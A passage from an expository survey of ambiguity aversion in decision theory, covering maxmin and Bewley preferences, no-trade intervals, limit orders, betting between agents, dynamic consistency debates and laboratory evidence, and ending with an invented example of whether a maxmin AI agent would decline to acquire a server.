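For the asset that pays 1 or 3, with the probability of 3 between 0.4 and 0.7, a dealer might offer to buy at 1.8 and sell at 2.4. Other traders with the same priors would accept neither offer. No one would be willing to trade at the midpoint, 2.1, so Easley and O'Hara argue that such quotes are a poor guide to an asset's "fair value".

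Easley and O'Hara's choice of Bewley's theory matters because many traders already owned the assets by 2007. Maxmin owners would sell at any price above 1.8, whereas Bewley owners would sell only above 2.4. Easley and O'Hara explain a lack of trade at existing quotes, and their explanation does not require dealers to stop quoting.

### Orders placed before the price is known

All these results assume that investors see the price before they act. Limit orders, which investors place before they see the price, remove the difference between ambiguity-averse investors and expected-utility maximizers. Greinecker and Kuzmics proved this for any investor who follows expected utility when the odds are known, and who never chooses an order if another order is better under every possible relation between prices and payoffs. Any order she chooses could also be the choice of an expected-utility investor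 with the same utility function and a single prior. The theorem covers maxmin, Choquet, smooth and Bewley preferences.

The proof builds on Howard Raiffa's 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Suppose a bettor can win a prize either by drawing a white ball from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. An ambiguity-averse bettor may choose the first urn. Raiffa pointed out that she would do better to choose the second and let a coin toss decide her guess, which gives her a one-half chance of winning whatever the mix. Similarly, if no single prior can justify an order, some random choice among orders beats it in every case. Because the price is itself uncertain, a single order that buys at some prices and shorts at others can do at least as well as that random choice.

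The theorem is consistent with ambiguity-averse investors sometimes not trading. But an expected-utility investor who believes that the price will always equal the asset's expected payoff is also content to stay out at every price, so inaction by people who can place such orders is no evidence of ambiguity aversion. The investor must also stick to her order, although she may want to cancel it once she sees the price.

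### When people bet against each other

Two risk-averse people with single priors can always find a bet that both like, unless their priors are identical. If one thinks an event has a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.56, both will like a small enough bet at odds in between. Yet most people rarely bet on the many things they disagree about.

*Sharing beliefs* (Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues, 2000) proves that maxmin agents have no reason to bet if and only if they share at least one prior. The result assumes that their total wealth is the same in every state, so everyone could be fully insured. Suppose one person puts the probability of an event between 0.4 and 0.7, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9. They do not bet, even though the midpoints of their ranges are 0.2 apart. If the second range were 0.75 to 0.9, both would want to bet at odds that imply a probability of 0.72.

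To see why one shared prior is enough, suppose everyone starts with certain wealth. The gains and losses from any bet add up to zero, so at least one person has an expected gain of zero or less under the shared prior. Her worst-case expected gain across all her priors is no higher, so she has no reason to take part. Conversely, if two people have no prior in common, some bet gives each of them a positive expected gain under every one of her own priors.

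With more than two people, a bet can be possible even if each pair shares a prior. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. Ann is sure that it will not be A, Bob that it will not be B and Carol that it will not be C, but otherwise they consider every probability possible. Ann and Bob share the prior that C is certain, so they will not bet with each other, and the same goes for the other pairs. But suppose all three agree that each will pay 2 if the event they ruled out occurs and receive 1 otherwise. Each then expects a sure gain of 1.

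Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2002) obtained a similar result for agents with capacities in *Sharing beliefs and the absence of betting in the Choquet expected utility*. The cores of the agents' capacities must have a prior in common, and the economy must be large.

Agents who share a prior won't bet against each other, but they can still trade for insurance. In Dana and Riedel's model, two such maxmin agents whose endowments offset each other trade until both are fully insured.

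## Repeated choices, new information and the charge of irrationality

A maxmin agent may refuse each of two bets that she would accept as a pair. If she is offered them one after the other, her caution seems to make her miss a sure gain. Philosophers and economists have used such cases, in which the agent chooses more than once or receives new information between choices, to argue that the maxmin rule is irrational.

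### Refusing two bets in a row

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on a proposition H, for instance that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

A bookmaker offers A and then, immediately afterwards, B. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between, and has utility linear in dollars. Together the bets pay $5 whether or not H is true. Elga's argument has three premises:

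1. A rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet, because refusing both leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever the truth about H.
2. An agent with a single probability for H always does so, since A has a positive expected value if P(H) is below 0.6 and B has one if P(H) is above 0.4.
3. No acceptable rule for an agent with a range of probabilities has the same effect.

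Elga concludes that a rational agent has a single probability for every proposition.

The third premise needs the most support. Some rules allow the agent to refuse both bets. Others require her to bet as if P(H) were at the midpoint of her range, but then the range serves little purpose. Under a third group, refusing A commits her to accepting B. Elga objects that an agent who has refused A faces the same consequences from B as an agent who never heard of A, so rationality cannot require them to choose differently.

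Elga at first counted maxmin among the rules that permit two refusals. Suppose P(H) ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Bet A is worth 15 − 25P(H) and bet B is worth 25P(H) − 10, so each has a worst-case value of −5, and the agent would refuse either if it were the only offer. But when she knows that both are coming, she can reason backwards from the second choice:

- If she has accepted A, adding B turns a position worth −5 into a sure 5, so she will accept B.
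- If she has refused A, B is worth −5 by itself, so she will refuse it.
- Her first choice is therefore between a sure 5 and 0. She accepts A, and then B.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted this calculation and withdrew the charge against maxmin, thanking Teddy Seidenfeld, who had made the point years earlier. Maxmin also meets Elga's demand about equal consequences. Refusing A does not affect what a maxmin agent does about B, and owning A affects it only because B is then a hedge. An agent with Bewley's preferences would still refuse both bets, since A cancels out of her comparison. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga did not establish the case against ranges of probabilities.

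The reply depends on the agent knowing that the second offer is coming. *Combining Bets* (2008), a philosophy blog post, had already considered an agent who does not know this. A maxmin agent in that position refuses A and later refuses B. She does not violate Elga's first premise, which applies only when she knows about both offers, but she misses a gain that an expected-utility agent with P(H) = 0.5 would have collected without any foresight.

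She may accept A even if she isn't certain that B will follow. Suppose she thinks that B will follow A with a known probability r, whether or not H is true. If she accepts A, she gets 5 if B arrives and otherwise holds a bet with a worst-case value of −5. Accepting A is therefore worth 5r − 5(1 − r) = 10r − 5, so she accepts it if r is above one half.

### Paying to avoid information

In other cases, foresight makes the agent avoid information. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent can pay 50 cents to bet on either side, and she receives $1.10 if she is right. Whichever side she picks, her worst-case expected profit is 0.4 × 110 − 50 = −6 cents, so she declines.

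Now suppose she tosses a second coin, which she knows to be fair, to decide which side to name. Her chance of winning is then one half for every p, as in Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg. The plan has an expected profit of 5 cents under every prior, so she accepts it. But if she sees how the fair coin landed before she pays, she faces an ordinary bet on one side and declines. She would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to see the toss until she has placed her bet. An expected-utility agent would never pay to avoid such information, since she could ignore it.

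Al-Najjar and Weinstein used cases like this in a general critique, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which appeared in a journal as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). One of their examples uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 others that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent chooses between two bets that each pay 10. Before she chooses, she may learn whether the drawn ball is yellow.

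| Bet | Worst-case value before the news | Worst-case value if the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

She at first prefers red or yellow, because she knows that exactly two thirds of the balls are one or the other. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black could be anything from one third to one, and she switches to black.

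An agent who does not foresee the switch can lose money for certain. Suppose she can have the bet on black or yellow for free, or pay 1 for the right to choose either bet after the news. She expects to stay with red or yellow, which is worth 5.67 after the payment, so she pays. If the ball is not yellow, she switches to black, and if it is yellow, both bets win. Either way, she gets the payoff of the free bet minus 1.

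An agent who foresees the switch avoids this trap, but she values the later choice at only 3.33 and would pay up to 3.33 to choose without the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard paying to avoid the news as irrational. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which an action is rational if the agent does not regret it after someone explains the analysis to her. They think a statistician who preferred not to look at data should be embarrassed.

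In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees that the agent who falls into the trap is irrational, but defends the one who avoids the news. He thinks her choice reflects the value of commitment rather than a dislike of information. In the example above, the news is useless even to an agent who can commit herself, because it adds no bets to those she already has.

Siniscalchi therefore changes the example to make the news useful. Without the news, the agent can bet either on black and yellow together or on red alone. With it, she can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow, and otherwise on either black or red. If she could commit to betting on red whenever the ball is not yellow, the news would raise the value of her best plan from 3.33 to 6.67. Because she cannot commit, she will choose black, which cancels the gain and leaves her plan worth 3.33 with or without the news.

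Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They compare the agent with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes to guard against an urge he cannot reason away. Unlike the smoker, an agent who dislikes the consequences of her decision rule can change the rule. Siniscalchi answers that if she has thought about those consequences and kept her preferences, critics who object are expressing their own tastes. This defence clears her of contradiction, but by her own initial assessment she would still be better off if she could bind herself.

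### Keeping to the plan

The dispute rests on a result that both sides accept. Siniscalchi describes two attractive properties of choice over time:

- Consequentialism means that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what can still happen.
- Dynamic consistency means that she is willing to carry out the plan that she judged best at the start.

Together, these properties are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle and the usual way of updating preferences. Ellsberg's players violate the sure-thing principle, so a theory that allows every attitude to ambiguity must drop at least one of these properties. The agent who avoided the news had given up dynamic consistency.

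Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. In their theory, the agent updates her priors in whatever way supports her original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with an example in which an investment of 3 raises the payoff on a yellow ball from 0 to 10. If the ball is not yellow, she then chooses a bet of 10 on black or on red.

If she invests, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If she does not, it is to bet on black, which is worth 3.33. So she invests, and on learning that the ball is not yellow she bets on red. If the investment had cost 4, she would have kept her money and bet on black after the same news, so her choice between red and black depends on a cost that she can no longer recover.

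To justify the bet on red, she has to discard every prior that gave red a probability below one sixth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Siniscalchi finds nothing inconsistent in the procedure but also has misgivings about it.

Epstein and Schneider took a third approach in 2003, which was to restrict the set of priors. Their condition, rectangularity, requires that for any two priors P and Q in the set, the set also contains the prior R defined by

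R(ω) = P(E) Q(ω | E)

for each state ω, where E is the piece of news that the agent would receive in that state. In words, she must be able to combine one prior's probabilities for the news with another prior's probabilities given the news. She can then calculate a plan's worst case in stages, first after each possible piece of news and then over the news itself. A plan that is best at the start remains best later.

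In the two-coin example, this consistency requires the agent to allow for a connection between coins that she knew to be unrelated. Her original priors gave the biased coin the same p whichever way the fair coin landed. A rectangular set must also include a prior under which the biased coin has a 0.4 probability of heads if the fair coin tells her to name heads, and 0.6 if it tells her to name tails. Under that prior, she wins with a probability of only 0.4 after either result, so letting the fair coin choose is worth −6 cents even before the toss. She therefore declines both before and after it.

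Requiring rectangularity causes a bigger problem in the urn example. To make the set rectangular for news about yellow, the agent must let the probability of black range from one ninth to one, even though she knows it is one third. The bet on red or yellow then has a worst-case value of zero, so she loses her original preference for it. If she learned only whether the ball was black, her set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information the agent receives, not just the kinds that cause no trouble.

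Knox (2002), in *Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, identifies another drawback of rectangular priors for investors. The range for the probability of a high return next year after a good year is unrelated to the range after a bad year, and to the range for this year, so the investor has no reason to think that this year's return is informative about next year's. Knox also proves that an agent who is dynamically consistent for a rich enough variety of possible news must have a single prior.

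### When data narrow the interval

Suppose balls are drawn from an urn with replacement, and an asset pays $100 if the next ball is red. The agent starts with a no-trade interval from $30 to $70 and applies Bayes' rule to each of her priors. Whether the draws narrow the interval depends on her priors.

In a favourable case, every prior treats the proportion of red balls as fixed but unknown. The initial estimates m range from 0.3 to 0.7, and each carries as much weight as ten draws. After n draws, of which k are red, the estimate is

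(10m + k)/(10 + n).

If 45 of 90 draws are red, the estimates range from 0.48 to 0.52 and the no-trade interval shrinks to $48–$52.

Suppose instead that each prior assigns probability 1 to a single proportion between 0.3 and 0.7. Draws then cannot change any prior's estimate for the next ball, so the interval stays at $30–$70 however much data the agent collects.

She could learn by using a different updating rule. Asano's (2004) *Portfolio Inertia and ε-Contaminations* compares two. The Fagin–Halpern rule updates every prior, as above. The Dempster–Shafer rule first discards all priors except those that gave the highest probability to what happened. After 45 red balls in 90 draws, this rule keeps only the proportion 0.5, and she has a single switch price of $50. However, the rule gives small samples too much weight. After one red ball, it keeps only the proportion 0.7, and she would pay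 up to $70 for the asset.

News can also widen the interval. Take an asset that pays $100 if the fair coin and the biased coin from the earlier example land the same way up. The probability of a match is one half under every prior, so the agent has a single switch price of $50. If she sees the fair coin land heads, the probability of a match becomes p, which could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If she sees tails, it becomes 1 − p, which has the same range. Either result gives her a no-trade interval from $40 to $60.

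Statisticians call this dilation. News B dilates an event A if the range of probabilities for A given B extends beyond the original range at both ends. Dilation also explains why the agent did not want to see the fair coin earlier. Naming whichever side it showed was a bet that the two coins would match.

Asano studies dilation for an agent like the one in Ellsberg's own proposal, whose priors give weight 1 − ε to a best guess p₀ and weight ε to any other distribution. After she observes an event E, both updating rules lead to the same set of priors. It has the same form, with the updated best guess and a new weight

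ε′ = ε/[(1 − ε)p₀(E) + ε].

This exceeds ε unless p₀ assigned E probability 1. Some of the other distributions did assign E probability 1, so its occurrence is evidence for them.

For example, let ε = 0.1, and suppose that an asset pays $100 or nothing with even odds under the best guess, p₀. The no-trade interval is $45–$55. The agent then observes an event that, under p₀, has probability one half and is independent of the asset's payoff. The weight ε′ is about 0.18, and the interval widens to about $41–$59. If the event's probability under p₀ had been 0.05, ε′ would be about 0.69.

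More informative news also moves the interval. Asano proves that the new interval still contains the whole old interval if ε is large enough relative to the change in the best guess. In the example with an event of probability one half, this holds if the news changes the probability of the high payoff by less than 5 percentage points. The width of the interval for this asset is $100 times the weight on other distributions, so every further observation that was not certain under p₀ widens it. Gathering data never makes an agent more willing to trade if the agent admits every possible distribution, even with a small weight.

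An agent therefore needs priors that let it learn from experience. The proven guarantees for artificial agents that learn under worst-case rules also depend on restricting the priors in this way.

### Acting as if against an opponent

Nate Soares, a researcher in AI safety, argues that an expected-utility agent can reproduce the maxmin agent's caution where it makes sense. Suppose such an agent believes a hostile opponent will see her bet and then set the biased coin's p between 0.4 and 0.6. She expects to lose 6 cents on either side, so, like the maxmin agent, she refuses each bet when they come separately but pays $1 for the pair, which returns $1.10 for certain.

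The belief is reasonable if a bookmaker knows more than the agent does. Soares objects that the maxmin agent acts this way even when she has no reason to suspect an opponent, and even if the coin has already landed. An expected-utility agent would drop her suspicion if the evidence went against it.

The comparison also clarifies the conflict between the maxmin agent's evaluations before and after the fair toss. Beforehand, she evaluates her plan as if the opponent must pick one p for both results. Once she has seen the result, she evaluates it as if he could pick again. Rectangularity removes the conflict by letting him pick a separate p for each result from the outset.

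In one of Soares's examples, a maxmin agent knows that one of two tennis players would win 99 out of 100 matches against the other, but she does not know which. Before they play, a bookmaker offers her odds of 2 to 1 on whichever player she likes. Under her worst prior, she has picked the weaker player and expects to lose 97 cents per dollar staked. She would refuse any odds below 99 to 1. An expected-utility agent who considers each player equally likely to be the stronger one expects to gain 50 cents per dollar at 2 to 1. The maxmin agent could secure the same expected gain by tossing a fair coin to choose a player, but only if she could commit to the bet before seeing how the coin lands.

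Soares also denies that the rule protects anyone from disaster, since it guards only against unknown odds. A variation on one of his examples shows the problem. An agent whose utility is linear in dollars can choose between two options:

- a known 1 per cent chance of winning $99,500 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000, which has an expected value of $5;
- a prize of $10 if H is true and $2 otherwise, where P(H) lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

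The second option is worth $3.60 in the worst case, so the maxmin agent takes the first and almost certainly loses $1,000. An expected-utility agent with P(H) = 0.5 values the second at $6 and takes it. Soares recommends dealing with ruinous gambles by giving large losses more weight in the utility function. A maxmin agent can do that too, so the example does not refute the rule, but it shows that she needs risk aversion as well as ambiguity aversion to avoid large losses.

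Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit carried over from life outside the laboratory, where people who offer bets often know more about the odds or can influence them. It is sensible to be wary of unknown odds when facing such an opponent. On this view, ambiguity aversion is a mistake when there is no opponent, as in experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. They argue that Ellsberg's basic experiment cannot distinguish such a mistake from a genuine taste for known odds.

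In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein nevertheless credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing a real weakness in the Bayesian method, which gave John no good reason to choose among his five estimates.

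## What experiments and household data show about people

Mukerji and Tallon's test for ambiguity requires offers at many prices and a comparison with known odds. Experiments on people meet these two requirements to different degrees.

### Balanced portfolios in a laboratory market

In *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010) ran laboratory markets in which traders did not know the probabilities of some states. Over a range of prices, many traders held portfolios that paid the same amount in each of these ambiguous states. Such a portfolio corresponds to the zero position in Dow and Werlang's theorem, because its payoff does not depend on which ambiguous state occurs.

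Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, objects that loss aversion could explain at least part of this. In a similar experiment by Choi and colleagues (2007), two states each had a known probability of one half, and several participants still chose nearly safe portfolios over a range of prices. Disappointment aversion, which Sautua counts as a form of loss aversion, predicts this behaviour even when the probabilities are known.

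### Fifty portfolios per person

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, combined known and unknown odds in one task. Their 154 subjects, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, each made 50 decisions. In each decision, a subject spent a budget on tokens in three accounts. A computer would then select one account, and each token in it would pay 50 cents. Subjects knew that one account had a one-third chance of being selected, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. Token prices changed at random between decisions, and the computer picked one decision to pay out.

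A subject who put equal amounts into the two ambiguous accounts removed her exposure to the unknown proportion. The kinked models, which include maxmin and α-maxmin, predict that an ambiguity-averse subject will hold equal amounts over a range of prices. Ahn and colleagues estimated a version in which the smaller ambiguous holding gets a share α of the two-thirds probability and the larger gets 1 − α.

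Suppose a subject holds equal amounts and considers moving a dollar from the second ambiguous account to the first. She gains 1/p₁ tokens in what becomes the larger holding, with weight 1 − α, and loses 1/p₂ tokens from the smaller one, with weight α. The move helps her only if p₁/p₂ is below (1 − α)/α. The same argument applies in the other direction, so she keeps the holdings equal as long as

(1 − α)/α ≤ p₁/p₂ ≤ α/(1 − α).

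With α = 0.6, she holds equal amounts whenever one price is between two thirds and one and a half times the other. With α = 0.5, which is expected utility, she does so only when the prices are equal. The smooth model also predicts exactly equal holdings only at a negligible set of prices.

Ahn and colleagues excluded the portfolios that were almost completely safe (20.0 per cent of the total) and those that put nearly everything into one account (6.5 per cent). In 32.4 per cent of the rest, the two ambiguous holdings were nearly equal (each 45 to 55 per cent of their sum). For the two pairings of an ambiguous account with the known one, the figures were 26.4 and 28.2 per cent.

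Near-equality alone is weak evidence of a kink. If an expected-utility subject with the median estimated risk aversion held 60 tokens in the two ambiguous accounts together, her holdings would count as nearly equal even if one price were 40 per cent higher than the other. The evidence for ambiguity aversion is therefore the gap of four to six percentage points between the pairs. Strong smooth ambiguity aversion would also bring the two holdings close together, although Ahn and colleagues take the clustering as evidence against the smooth model.

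They then estimated α for each subject. At the 5 per cent significance level, they could not reject expected utility for 65.6 per cent of subjects. Another 24.7 per cent were significantly averse to ambiguity, and 9.7 per cent significantly sought it. Some of the 65.6 per cent may still not be indifferent to ambiguity, because 50 choices, some of them mistaken, leave a wide margin of error. In an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007), only 28 of 142 subjects counted as neutral towards ambiguity, but his method did not allow for mistakes.

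Many subjects also tended to equalize their holdings of the known account and an ambiguous one, which ambiguity aversion does not explain. Ahn and colleagues therefore added a parameter for pessimism, the overweighting of bad outcomes, as in rank-dependent utility. In this larger model, only 10.4 per cent of subjects were significantly averse to ambiguity, while 24.7 per cent were significantly pessimistic or optimistic.

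Paying subjects for only one randomly chosen decision may have hidden some ambiguity aversion, because a subject can then treat her decisions as hedges for one another, much as an investor can with limit orders. Dembo and colleagues cite an Ellsberg experiment in which this payment method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion. They consider the problem less serious in the portfolio task, because subjects did not know which prices they would face later.

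### One probability or several

Estimates of α depend on the assumed utility function, and Ahn and colleagues assumed an exponential form. Dembo and colleagues reanalysed the same 154 subjects' choices without assuming any form. They gave each subject a score for each theory, based on how much her budgets would have to shrink before her choices became consistent with it. A score of 0.9 means that, according to the theory, she wasted up to a tenth of her budget.

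The kinked model scored higher for 66 subjects (42.9 per cent), and the single-probability theory scored higher for 69 (44.8 per cent). The two tied for the other 19. The single-probability theory tested here is much broader than expected utility because it covers any preferences that treat the three accounts as equally likely, including rank-dependent ones. Some of the 69 may therefore have no-trade intervals too, but for reasons other than ambiguity.

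Neither theory fits everyone closely. Expected utility scores above 0.9 for 28.6 per cent of subjects. Matching each subject with whichever of the two broader theories fits her better raises the figure to 50.0 per cent. The figure is at most 68.2 per cent for all multiple-prior models that treat the ambiguous accounts alike, including smooth models. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model separately, because its predictions depend on several unknown functions.

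Some individuals show the kink much more clearly than the averages suggest. One subject put nearly equal amounts into the ambiguous accounts in almost every decision, and a different amount into the account with known odds. For this subject, expected utility scores 0.66 and the kinked model scores 0.85.

Dembo and colleagues also compared these subjects with 168 others who did the same task but knew that each account had a one-third chance. The two groups' scores for expected utility had statistically indistinguishable distributions, so unknown odds did not make people less consistent with it overall. But the subjects who faced unknown odds departed systematically from a single probability. Allowing the split of probability between the ambiguous accounts to vary from choice to choice improved their scores more than it improved those of simulated subjects who made random errors.

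### Keeping the first gamble

Nobody started the portfolio task with a position, so it could not test for Bewley's kind of inertia. Sautua tested for it with 100 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. Of these, 51 faced known odds. They picked five numbers and one of two ten-sided dice, and would win $10 if their die showed one of their numbers. The other 49 faced ambiguity. They picked a colour and one of two bags, and would win $10 if a ball drawn from their bag matched the colour. Each bag held ten red and blue balls, in a proportion only an assistant knew. Sautua then offered everyone ten cents to switch to the other die or bag.

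A maxmin participant has no reason to think one bag better than the other, so both have the same worst case and she switches for the ten cents. A Bewley participant may refuse, because under some of her priors the original bag is better by more than ten cents. With the dice, both theories predict a switch, since each die wins with probability one half.

Many participants still kept their original die, so much inertia has nothing to do with ambiguity. Inertia was more common with the bags, as Bewley's theory predicts.

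In the next stage, participants could play both gambles for $5 each instead of one for $10. More of them did so under ambiguity, and the difference came from people who had earlier refused to switch. This is hard to reconcile with Bewley's theory, because a risk-neutral agent who keeps her bag because the other might be worse should refuse to exchange half of it for the same reason. Sautua concludes that none of the major theories of ambiguity predicts both the refusal to switch and the choice to play both gambles.

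Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested directly for incomplete preferences in choices between risky and ambiguous prospects. About half of their participants made choices that conflict with any theory that assumes both completeness and certainty-independence. Maxmin expected utility assumes both, so it cannot explain these participants' choices with any set of priors.

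People may make such choices because they cannot rank the prospects, as in Bewley's theory, or because they can rank them all but like to randomize between an ambiguous prospect and a risky one. Certainty-independence rules out the second explanation, because a prospect with known odds cannot hedge an ambiguous one. In a further experiment with participants who chose this way, Cettolin and Riedl found that about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomize, and the rest fitted both descriptions. If these proportions carry over, between a quarter and a third of all participants fit incomplete preferences.

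The two explanations may be hard to distinguish. *Difficult Decisions*, which describes another experiment on incomplete preferences, reports that choices inconsistent with subjective expected utility usually also violate very general theories of complete preferences. But it found that people who showed signs of incompleteness tended to randomize deliberately.

Preferences may be incomplete for reasons other than ambiguity. In the portfolio task, a subject sometimes chose one portfolio when she could have afforded another, and later chose the second when she could have afforded the first. Dembo and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign of incompleteness. The median subject made four reversals, both in the group that didn't know the odds and in the comparison group that did.

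### Avoiding an urn with better odds

Every multiple-prior model assumes that people avoid ambiguity because the unknown odds might be bad. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested this with a gamble in which the unknown odds cannot be bad. A participant draws two balls from an urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and wins $3 if they have the same colour. If p is the proportion of red balls, she wins with probability

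p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

An urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls gives her exactly a one-half chance of winning. An urn with unknown contents gives her a chance of at least one half, for example 0.52 if it holds 60 red balls out of 100. A maxmin or α-maxmin agent should therefore like the unknown urn at least as much as the known one.

Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 people online, chosen to match the United States population in age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed checks on attention and consistency. Participants stated the sure amount they considered as good as each gamble. About 45 per cent valued the known urn more highly than the unknown one. The average values were $1.10 for the known urn and $1.01 for the unknown one.

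Most participants seem to have understood that an uneven mix helps them. A group of 179 also valued two-ball gambles on urns whose contents they partly knew. On average, they valued the gamble at $0.99 for an urn with 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, $1.32 for one with 60 to 100, and $2.08 for one with 95 to 100. Valuing these gambles first did not make people less likely to avoid the unknown urn.

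Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out another misunderstanding, that people imagined someone refilling the urn between draws. If people made this mistake, maxmin could still explain their choices. If the proportion of red could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at each draw separately, the worst case is 0.3 for one draw and 0.7 for the other. The chance of a match is then only 0.42, and a maxmin agent would prefer the known urn.

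Results from a variant of the gamble count against this defence. Some participants also considered drawing the first ball from the unknown urn and the second from the known one. The second ball matches the first with probability one half, whatever the first ball's colour and even if the unknown urn is refilled. Participants still valued this gamble significantly less than two draws from the known urn. They may not have worked out that the odds were even, but if they had, no set of priors can explain their valuations.

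Part of the aversion seems to be a dislike of complicated gambles. Participants valued a single draw from the known urn at $1.18 on average and two draws from it at $1.10, although both gambles have a one-half chance of winning. This 8-cent difference, which involves no ambiguity, is about half of the 17-cent difference between the single draw and the ambiguous two-ball gamble. Jabarian and Lazarus also report a strong correlation between aversion to ambiguity in Ellsberg's original bets and aversion to compound lotteries, in which a known random process determines the contents of the urn.

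### Households and shares

Many households own no shares. Dow and Werlang's theorem would predict this if the market price fell within those households' no-trade intervals. *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, by Stephen Dimmock and colleagues, uses a representative survey of households in the United States. It measures ambiguity aversion with questions based on Ellsberg's urns and compares the answers with people's actual investments. As theory predicts, people who were more averse to ambiguity were less likely to own shares.

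This association supports a role for ambiguity but does not show that preferences have a kink, because a fixed cost of owning shares would produce the same association. The investor described earlier expects an excess return of 4 per cent a year from a stock with a volatility of 20 per cent. If her risk aversion is 2, access to the stock is worth about 1 per cent of her wealth a year, or $100 on savings of $10,000. If her risk aversion is 4, it is worth only $50. If owning shares costs $75 a year in fees and effort, the more cautious investor stays out, although she would buy some shares without that cost. Smooth ambiguity aversion has much the same effect as this extra risk aversion, so together with a fixed cost it could also keep a household out of the market.

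Some pension savers show inertia at a position other than zero. Sautua describes data that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1988 on a large American pension plan, which offered one fund of bonds, loans and property and another of shares. Almost half of the members initially split their contributions equally between the two, and allocations hardly changed from year to year, although members could change them at no cost. Sautua suggests that ambiguity may explain part of this. But the data include no comparison group with known returns, and in Sautua's own experiment many people kept their first choice even when they knew the odds.

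### How wide the interval is

The portfolio experiment gives the best estimate of the interval's size. Suppose an asset pays $100 if the computer selects one of the ambiguous accounts and nothing if it selects the other, and the trade is cancelled if it selects the known account. In the kinked model, a subject buys this asset at prices below 100(1 − α) dollars and shorts it at prices above 100α dollars. The table shows these two price limits for the distribution of α estimates that Ahn and colleagues report.

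| Percentile of subjects | Estimated α | No-trade interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.467 | None |
| 50th | 0.506 | $49.40–$50.60 |
| 75th | 0.562 | $43.80–$56.20 |
| 90th | 0.632 | $36.80–$63.20 |
| 95th | 0.706 | $29.40–$70.60 |

The median subject's interval is about a dollar wide, but a quarter of subjects have intervals of $12 or more. The $30 to $70 range in the earlier Urn I examples would be typical only of the most ambiguity-averse 5 per cent or so.

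Even these figures probably overstate how much people differ. A tenth of the estimates are below 0.42. Some of those subjects may seek ambiguity, but others have low estimates because of errors in their choices, and similar errors must have raised some of the other estimates. Dembo and colleagues, who allowed any form of utility function, found that the best-fitting α was below 0.65 for nearly everyone. When several values fitted a subject equally well, though, they recorded the one closest to 0.5.

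Ahn and colleagues rejected α = 1 for every ambiguity-averse subject. This rules out a maxmin investor who considers every split of probability between the two ambiguous accounts possible, but not one with a smaller set of priors, because choices do not reveal α and the set of priors separately.

Allowing for pessimism barely changes the size of the ambiguity effect. In the larger model, the ambiguity parameter alone implies an interval of about $44 to $56 at the 75th percentile and $36 to $64 at the 90th, almost the same as in the table. The number of significantly ambiguity-averse subjects fell mainly because two attitudes are harder to estimate than one from the same 50 choices.

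Pessimism can cause more inertia than ambiguity aversion does. At the 90th percentile of each parameter, ambiguity aversion adds 0.09 to the weight on a bad outcome, while pessimism adds 0.22, even when the odds are known. A wide no-trade interval is therefore poor evidence that a person is ambiguity averse unless it is compared with their interval when the odds are known.

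## Whether an agent that refuses bets also refuses resources

Most people's no-trade intervals seem narrow, but an AI agent could have a much wider one if its design or training gave it a large set of priors. Such an agent would turn down many bets. Acquiring money, computing power or access to a system is often a bet too, because the agent gives something up now for an uncertain return. This suggests the agent would be slow to acquire resources.

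### From no-trade to restraint

The argument for restraint has five premises:

1. The agent ranks its options by the maxmin rule.
2. The expected return on the resource differs across the agent's priors.
3. If the agent does nothing, it gets a certain outcome.
4. The resource does not hedge anything the agent already has.
5. The price of the resource lies between the lower and upper expectations of its return.

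Dow and Werlang's theorem implies that an agent that meets these conditions does not acquire the resource. The premise about hedging matters only if the outcome of the agent's present plans is uncertain, since otherwise it has nothing to hedge. The argument is valid, so its force depends on how often agents and resources fit the premises.

### A server that costs two tasks

In this invented example, an AI agent's utility is the expected number of tasks it completes. It can obtain a server by giving up 2 tasks' worth of work. The server lets it complete 1 extra task in state L and 3 in state H, and the probability of H lies between 0.4 and 0.7. These are the payoffs of the asset in the earlier sections, so the server's lower expectation is 1.8 and its upper expectation is 2.4.

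Suppose first that the agent will complete 10 tasks for certain without the server. With it, the agent completes 9 in state L and 11 in state H. Under the worst prior, the expected number is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 11 = 9.8, so a maxmin agent declines the server. An expected-utility agent with P(H) = 0.55 expects 10.1 tasks and obtains it.

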